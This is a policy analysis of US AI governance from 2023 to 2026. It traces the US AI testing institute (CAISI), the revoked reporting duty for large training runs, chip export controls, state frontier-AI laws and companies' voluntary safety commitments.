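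Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails. The same president and party had been in power a year before, so this turnover came from an administration changing its mind. The shift did not last in that form. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that before the end of May the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new agreements.

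On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would still test models and share results inside the government. The officials worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model helps with an attack could help an attacker.

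The order also moved some of the work elsewhere, requiring the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order was assigning a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

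On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, in a letter to let CAISI publish again (Budd, 2026). His argument was mainly about competition. He said that CAISI's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and that publishing findings helped other researchers build on them (full text in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

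The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, including how well it resisted attempts to get round its safeguards. Later that month NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute that assessed another Chinese model. On 24 November CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft guide, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it.

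Even the work on Chinese models became narrower. The administration's July 2025 action plan had directed CAISI to study whether those models repeated Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. If so, the administration probably did not simply keep whatever work suited its China policy.

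CAISI's results also seem to have had little effect on the government's largest decision about AI models that summer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic took them offline. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director reportedly briefed officials. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the former AI adviser David Sacks, none of whom was legally required to consider CAISI's findings.

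### Who runs it

In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Many observers suspected he was removed because he had worked at Anthropic, which had fallen out with the administration earlier that year over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official says only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

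His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), although the department's April statement had called Fall the next director and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

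Meanwhile, control of CAISI was moving towards the White House. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to manage it jointly with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

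Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published on 8 November, appears as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the body more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

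The story also says CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which is too sweeping given the two assessments in July. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the informality is itself a problem, because Lutnick remains answerable for staff who may be taking instructions from someone else. If a formal order had moved the office, Congress could see who was responsible for it.

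### Money and a place in law

Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress's regular spending bills and $5 million from the first half of a two-year government loan. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million and put it at about one-eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons are roughly consistent, since they suggest British budgets of just under $90 million and about $80 million.

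Two proposals in Congress would establish CAISI in law. The more modest one, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would codify CAISI's existing duties and authorise $20 million, the most that House spending rules then allowed. That is twice CAISI's regular funding but only $5 million more than it had that year with the loan. The bill would also commission a study of whether to take CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers would go further and move it to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

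Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which all but ended its chances in that Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

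Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the smaller bill to let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It would probably do less to address what happened in 2026, when the administration did not want to abolish CAISI but made decisions without it.

### Did the institute survive?

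The institute is now called CAISI. Its staff still test models but share fewer of the results with the public. Its legal authority was limited from the start and still rests largely on directions from the commerce secretary and the consent of companies. Its resources have fared best. It has more money than the spare funds it started with, and its agreements cover five leading developers instead of two. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined in April 2024, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026.

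The testing survived the change of party in 2025 better than the order did, and one explanation is that it served several agendas at once. People worried about catastrophic accidents wanted it, and so did officials concerned with weapons and hacking, politicians focused on competition with China, and companies that liked having an outside tester. OpenAI asked the government to strengthen CAISI a few days before the halt to CAISI's reports. Budd and Khanna, who belong to opposing parties, both defended CAISI's publications partly by pointing to China.

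But a body that serves several agendas can lose the parts of its work that matter to only one of them. The mandate no longer included standards for labelling AI-generated content or the aim of common safety practice with allies. Competition with China protected the testers, but it also influenced which models they could discuss in public.

The other reading is that the staff stayed but lost their independence. The removal of Burns, the instruction to stop publishing and the reporting line to the White House are good evidence for this, but it exaggerates how independent the institute was to begin with. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement of Kelly's appointment, Biden's economic adviser, Lael Brainard, looked forward to her continuing "to advance the President's agenda on AI". The institute always answered to a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss. Under Biden it could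 work at some distance from the White House because the two had much the same goals, but no rule protected that distance once their goals diverged.

The first reading better explains why the body still exists, and the second better explains what it can now achieve. If AI advances quickly, CAISSI can still warn officials about dangerous models, perhaps more easily from inside the White House, but the Mythos decision suggests that they may not act on its warnings. If AI advances slowly, CAISSI would be valuable for its standards, but these depend on publication, which officials restricted in June 2026 with a single instruction.

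## What happened to the duty to report large AI training runs?

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required anyone training a very large model to tell the Commerce Department, whereas the AI Safety Institute could test a model only if the company agreed. The reporting requirement lasted about a year, until Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Its threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations, now appears in laws in California and New York.

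### What companies had to report

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, treats training compute as a useful stand-in for a model's abilities because models trained with more of it tend to do better on tests. Compute is also practical for regulators because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests have to wait until the model exists.

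Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to impose the duty. It set the general threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but only 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the general threshold. A separate threshold covered computing clusters (large groups of linked chips) in a single data centre that were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The secretary was supposed to replace all these starting values and then keep the new ones up to date.

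Developers had to report any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from intruders. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it) and how they guarded them. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The dangers the order listed were help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

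The duty covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, so officials should have heard about a large run before it began, though companies did not need permission to train.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president demand information from industry to assess whether it can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that Biden had stretched a law about military supplies to cover commercial software. The department answered that arms makers already put AI into aircraft, radar and cyber defences, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure.

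### From 10²⁶ operations to chips and days

Nvidia's H100 was the standard training chip of 2024. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, counting the 16-bit arithmetic common in training and ignoring a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the multiplications. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they reach 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Assume too that nothing breaks down and that every operation goes into one training run. Then:

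10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 29 days, and a cluster of 20,000 would take 145. At $2 per chip-hour, either run would cost about $140 million. Reaching the biological threshold would take only 100 chips running for 29 days and cost about $140,000.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 246 million H100-hours. That works out to about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, somewhat faster than the example assumes. At that speed, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

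### The first reports and the unfinished rule

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. On 29 January the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel the most powerful developers to report. The department had also proposed a related rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained the most powerful models.

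The survey collected information once, but the order called for it on an ongoing basis. The department therefore proposed a permanent system in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls and surveys the defence industry, announced the proposal in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), where it called the January survey a pilot.

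The full proposal is in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Once a company had reported, it could stop only after confirming for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing more to declare.

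The bureau also raised the connection speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, which would have let a company avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning, and left biological models to a separate survey. It expected the new respondents to spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

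The department took more than seven months to get from the survey to the proposal. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump took office, so he could end the duty by revoking the order. If the rule had been final, officials would normally have needed notice and comment to repeal it, though they might have just stopped enforcing it.

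The department's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish it, since agencies often leave old entries on these lists, and no final rule is known to have followed.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that gave the Commerce Department its survey powers, so a later president could demand the same reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. In June 2026, the Trump administration instead issued Executive Order 14409, which created a category of "covered frontier models" for national security review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that oversight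 as voluntary, with no licensing or approval before release.

### Did any model cross the threshold in time?

No model released while the order was in force appears to have used more than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, about four weeks after the revocation. The largest model in the list released under the order is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold.

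But the duty applied to training as well as release, and Grok 3 seems to have crossed the threshold before Trump took office. In early January 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced that the model had finished pretraining, the main phase of training, using ten times as much compute as Grok 2 (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put Grok 3 at 3 × 10²⁶. Its direct estimate for Grok 3 is higher, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. On either figure, xAI should have reported the run. The Act keeps such reports confidential, so the public can't check whether it did.

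These estimates are uncertain because few companies publish their training compute. Epoch AI infers many of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it gives no figure for OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. An undisclosed run could also have crossed the threshold earlier. Still, the Commerce Department held a similar view in September 2024. It thought the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies met either the model or the cluster threshold.

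The cluster threshold became relevant sooner, but it was hard to apply because the order did not specify which arithmetic precision to use. In September 2024 xAI switched on Colossus, a cluster in Tennessee with 100,000 H100 chips, more than any other cluster at the time, according to Fortune (2024). An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster could do 9.9 × 10¹⁹, about 1% below the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, it could do nearly double the threshold.

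The duty thus covered very few training runs while it was in force. A planner who judged it by its results in 2024 would have missed its main purpose, which was to give officials a working channel to the companies before the largest runs began. Trump ended the duty just as it was starting to matter. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

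### California, New York and the European Union

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill that also used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

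Both laws put their main duties on developers that exceed the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. The European Union's AI Act has no such revenue test. Epoch AI notes that the Act uses 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The 100,000 H100s in the chip example would reach that level in under three days.

| | Executive Order 14110 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
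|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models; 10²⁰ per second for clusters | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning; main duties also need revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶; revenue above $500 million | 10²⁵, which creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Main duties | Report training plans, security, who holds the weights, and red-team results | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Notify within two weeks of meeting the threshold; test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
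| Recipient | Commerce Department, in confidence | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
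| Status in December 2026 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

The two states kept the number but changed what it triggers. Neither law requires companies to tell officials about planned large training runs, which was the most distinctive requirement in Biden's order. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only internally, so officials may learn something about a system before the public can use it. Reports under the order were secret. People outside government now see far more, because anyone can read a published safety framework and compare it with what the company does.

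The EU kept more of the original idea. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, so notice can arrive before training ends. The provider may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

For an American planner, the state laws are a partial replacement. They cover the companies that matter most, since nearly all leading American developers are based in California or do business there. But a state emergency office lacks the federal government's intelligence agencies and classified facilities, and federal attempts to override state AI laws put both statutes at some risk.

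### Chip controls under two presidents

The Biden administration used the 10²⁶ figure once more in its last full week, when the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and arms-embargoed countries including China and Russia could not buy them at all. Companies would also need licences to export the weights of some models above a compute threshold, which the law firm Quarles gives as 10²⁶ operations in *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*.

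Trump left the Diffusion Rule in place on his first day, but in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was abandoning the rule. Officials said they would not enforce it, although they had not formally repealed it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the Diffusion Rule "remains codified and legally in effect". A new government can therefore also disable an agency rule by not enforcing it, which is much faster than notice and comment.

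After that, policy swung back and forth within a single administration. In January 2026 the department began reviewing exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal, with conditions such as outside testing in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It also drafted a rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, then withdrew the draft on 13 March (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). The department had promised that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome" framework. Reuters reported that people who had seen the draft thought it looked quite burdensome too, and that a former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

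By the summer, policy had changed direction again, toward tighter export controls. On 31 May the department issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when the buyer is a subsidiary in another country (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). Less than two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in a letter to the company. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter named the models, so officials did not need a compute threshold. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented.

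A rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres outside China. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Biden's Diffusion Rule had also been meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centres, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier pointed out. The administration returned to that aim 18 months after dismissing Biden's rule as overreaching.

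Chip controls seem to have outlasted the reporting duty because politicians in both parties wanted to limit China's access to advanced AI, while the reports burdened American companies and belonged to an order that Trump had campaigned against. Legal form does not explain the difference, since both measures rested on statutes that give the executive wide discretion (the Defense Production Act for the reports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the chips). Presenting a measure as a matter of national security was not enough to preserve it either, since the Commerce Department had justified the reporting rule almost entirely in terms of defence.

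Even so, that shared aim preserved export controls much better than it preserved their specific rules. In January 2025, a planner could have predicted with some confidence that the United States would still control chip exports at the end of 2026, but could not have safely planned around which chips China would be allowed to buy or which countries would need permission.

### Losing support and going out of date

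Lost political support ended the reporting duty, but changes in how companies train models would have weakened it anyway.

Until 2024, most language model developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. New methods then made post-training far more productive, particularly for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods can reduce the pretraining needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though it performed better on many useful tasks.

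Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, GPT-5 was below the threshold as well, and one of the most capable models in the world would not have triggered a report through its training compute even if Biden's order had still been in force that August. The estimate may be too low. Epoch AI later used a figure of about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations at $2 per chip-hour and the speed assumed earlier. But a tenth of that would still be far below the threshold.

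A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In Epoch AI's middle projection, more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2030, many of them well behind the leading models by then. Officials might have to read hundreds of reports on ordinary products while a smaller, more dangerous model fell below the threshold.

It is also becoming harder to say what counts as training. A developer can use a large model to generate the data that trains a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did not settle this. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original run. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

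A compute threshold still works reasonably well as a first filter if officials can then ask what a model can do, as the bureau's follow-up questions would have let them. Regulators can also change the threshold or add other tests. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute at GPT-5 to be temporary, because developers would run out of easy gains from post-training and go back to larger runs.

The laws give different people the power to change these thresholds. Biden's order required the commerce secretary to update them regularly. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without passing a new law. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, so that threshold is safer from a hostile governor but more likely to go out of date.

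If a planner had tested the reporting duty against a future in which developers can train more capable models with less compute, they would have seen that the threshold needed to be flexible, but not that the rule needed to be final before January 2025.

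## What happened to the voluntary commitments of AI companies?

Nobody formally cancelled the safety promises that AI companies made to Biden's White House in July 2023. They were not part of any order, so Trump could not end them by revoking one, as he did with the reporting duty. In September 2026, twenty months into his second term, he signed a new set of promises with several of the same companies.

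### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The announcement lists eight promises. For safety, the companies would test models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers. For security, they would protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and help outsiders report flaws. To earn public trust, they would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems could and could not do, study risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

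The promises covered less than they appeared to. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they at first applied only to models more powerful than any already released. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and the White House then changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

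The commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out in 2023. The White House said only that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Any pressure on the companies therefore depended on an administration that cared about the commitments and stayed in office.

The next set of promises was more demanding. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including xAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China, had agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would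 stay below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

The signatories had agreed to a stopping rule, but each would set its own threshold, measure its own models against it and decide for itself whether to stop. They could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

### How far the companies kept their word

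Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

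The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, met four (13%). The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect the promises were closer to what the original signatories did anyway.

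Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's summary gives the average for this promise as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure cannot be right if, as the paper also reports, no company met all three indicators. Even if the other five companies met two each, the average across all 16 would be only 21%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but many got full points because they made no images or audio to mark. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

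These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can understate or overstate how well companies kept their promises. Apart from the promise on public reporting, companies had not agreed to publish proof, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The scores can also be too high, because every company got a point for reporting what its models could do, which companies do anyway to sell them. The study cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it does not compare the companies' conduct with what they would have done without the promises.

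The Seoul commitments were easier to test, since a company either published a framework on time or it didn't. By late 2025, 20 organisations had signed, and eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap to a full score by adopting measures already in their peers' frameworks.

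A low score here means that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had broken a promise. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at important points, including the decision to pause development. A low score is not itself a broken promise, because the Seoul text did not require companies to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. But Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which is a lapse under the Seoul text because it allowed changes only with public reasons.

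### After January 2025

Before Trump took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that he would not honour the 2023 commitments in full. She expected less federal pressure on companies and less attention to safety. It is hard to establish whether the companies then did less, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before the inauguration. Their scores describe the companies under Biden, who had asked for the commitments.

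The record of Anthropic, the highest scorer on safety frameworks, suggests that companies kept publishing safety documents longer than they kept their strictest promises. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing an account of how it met its voluntary commitments. It cited the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct alongside its safety practices. It did not cite the 2023 White House pledges there, although it had promised Biden many of the same practices, such as outside testing and public reports on each model.

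In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy that serves as its voluntary safety framework. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the company dropped its commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now lack robust commitments against releasing models they judge highly dangerous. All three had made a similar commitment in Seoul. Anthropic says the revision reflects its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risks.

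The change of government does not fully explain why the commitments weakened. The post attributes the weakening to profit, and competition between the companies would have grown under any president. But a White House that still wanted the promises kept could have objected publicly, and a company considering a weaker policy in early 2026 had little reason to expect that.

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with that law and kept its older policy as a voluntary one, which it can change whenever it likes.

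### The administration changes course in 2026

By May 2026 the Trump administration was preparing an order on testing advanced models. Several companies planned to send executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that this draft had stricter requirements than the order he eventually signed. Some officials wanted to make testing mandatory, but David Sacks, who still advised Trump after leaving his post as White House AI czar, helped keep it voluntary and shorten the government's time with each model.

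Trump signed the narrower order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. Accounts of the review period differ, but the order's wording, in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), is fairly clear. Officials were to design a framework with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
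2. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could start work on 1 September, two months before the public release. But the developer can decline to take part. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

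The order was the White House's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first, but the Commerce Department's testing body had already examined unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The order added a role for the security agencies and a standard procedure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check, and that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

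Officials had until 1 August, 60 days in all, to design the framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders could know very little beyond the fact that the tests measured hacking ability and that companies could refuse them.

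On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost word for word. The first is the company's own monitoring of its models. The second is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, the third is an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives all their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

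*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves, but the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The promises of 2023 and 2026 compared

| | July 2023, under Biden | September 2026, under Trump |
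|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external tests before release, covering biological and cyber risks and wider effects on society | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| External audit | Independent experts do part of the testing; nobody checks whether companies keep their promises | An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether each company's controls work |
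| Security | Protect unreleased model weights; help outsiders report flaws | Make sure models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways; nothing on weights in the four layers |
| Publication | Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Report to a committee of the board; nothing on publication in the four layers |
| Enforcement | None; the White House will remind companies of their responsibilities | None; "morally binding", with possible laws later |

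The 2026 accord is stronger on checking than the 2023 commitments. The companies promised in 2023 to have outsiders test their models, and in 2026 to have outsiders test their safeguards, which is closer to what auditors do in other industries. Checking was a weakness of the earlier frameworks. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for involving internal auditors.

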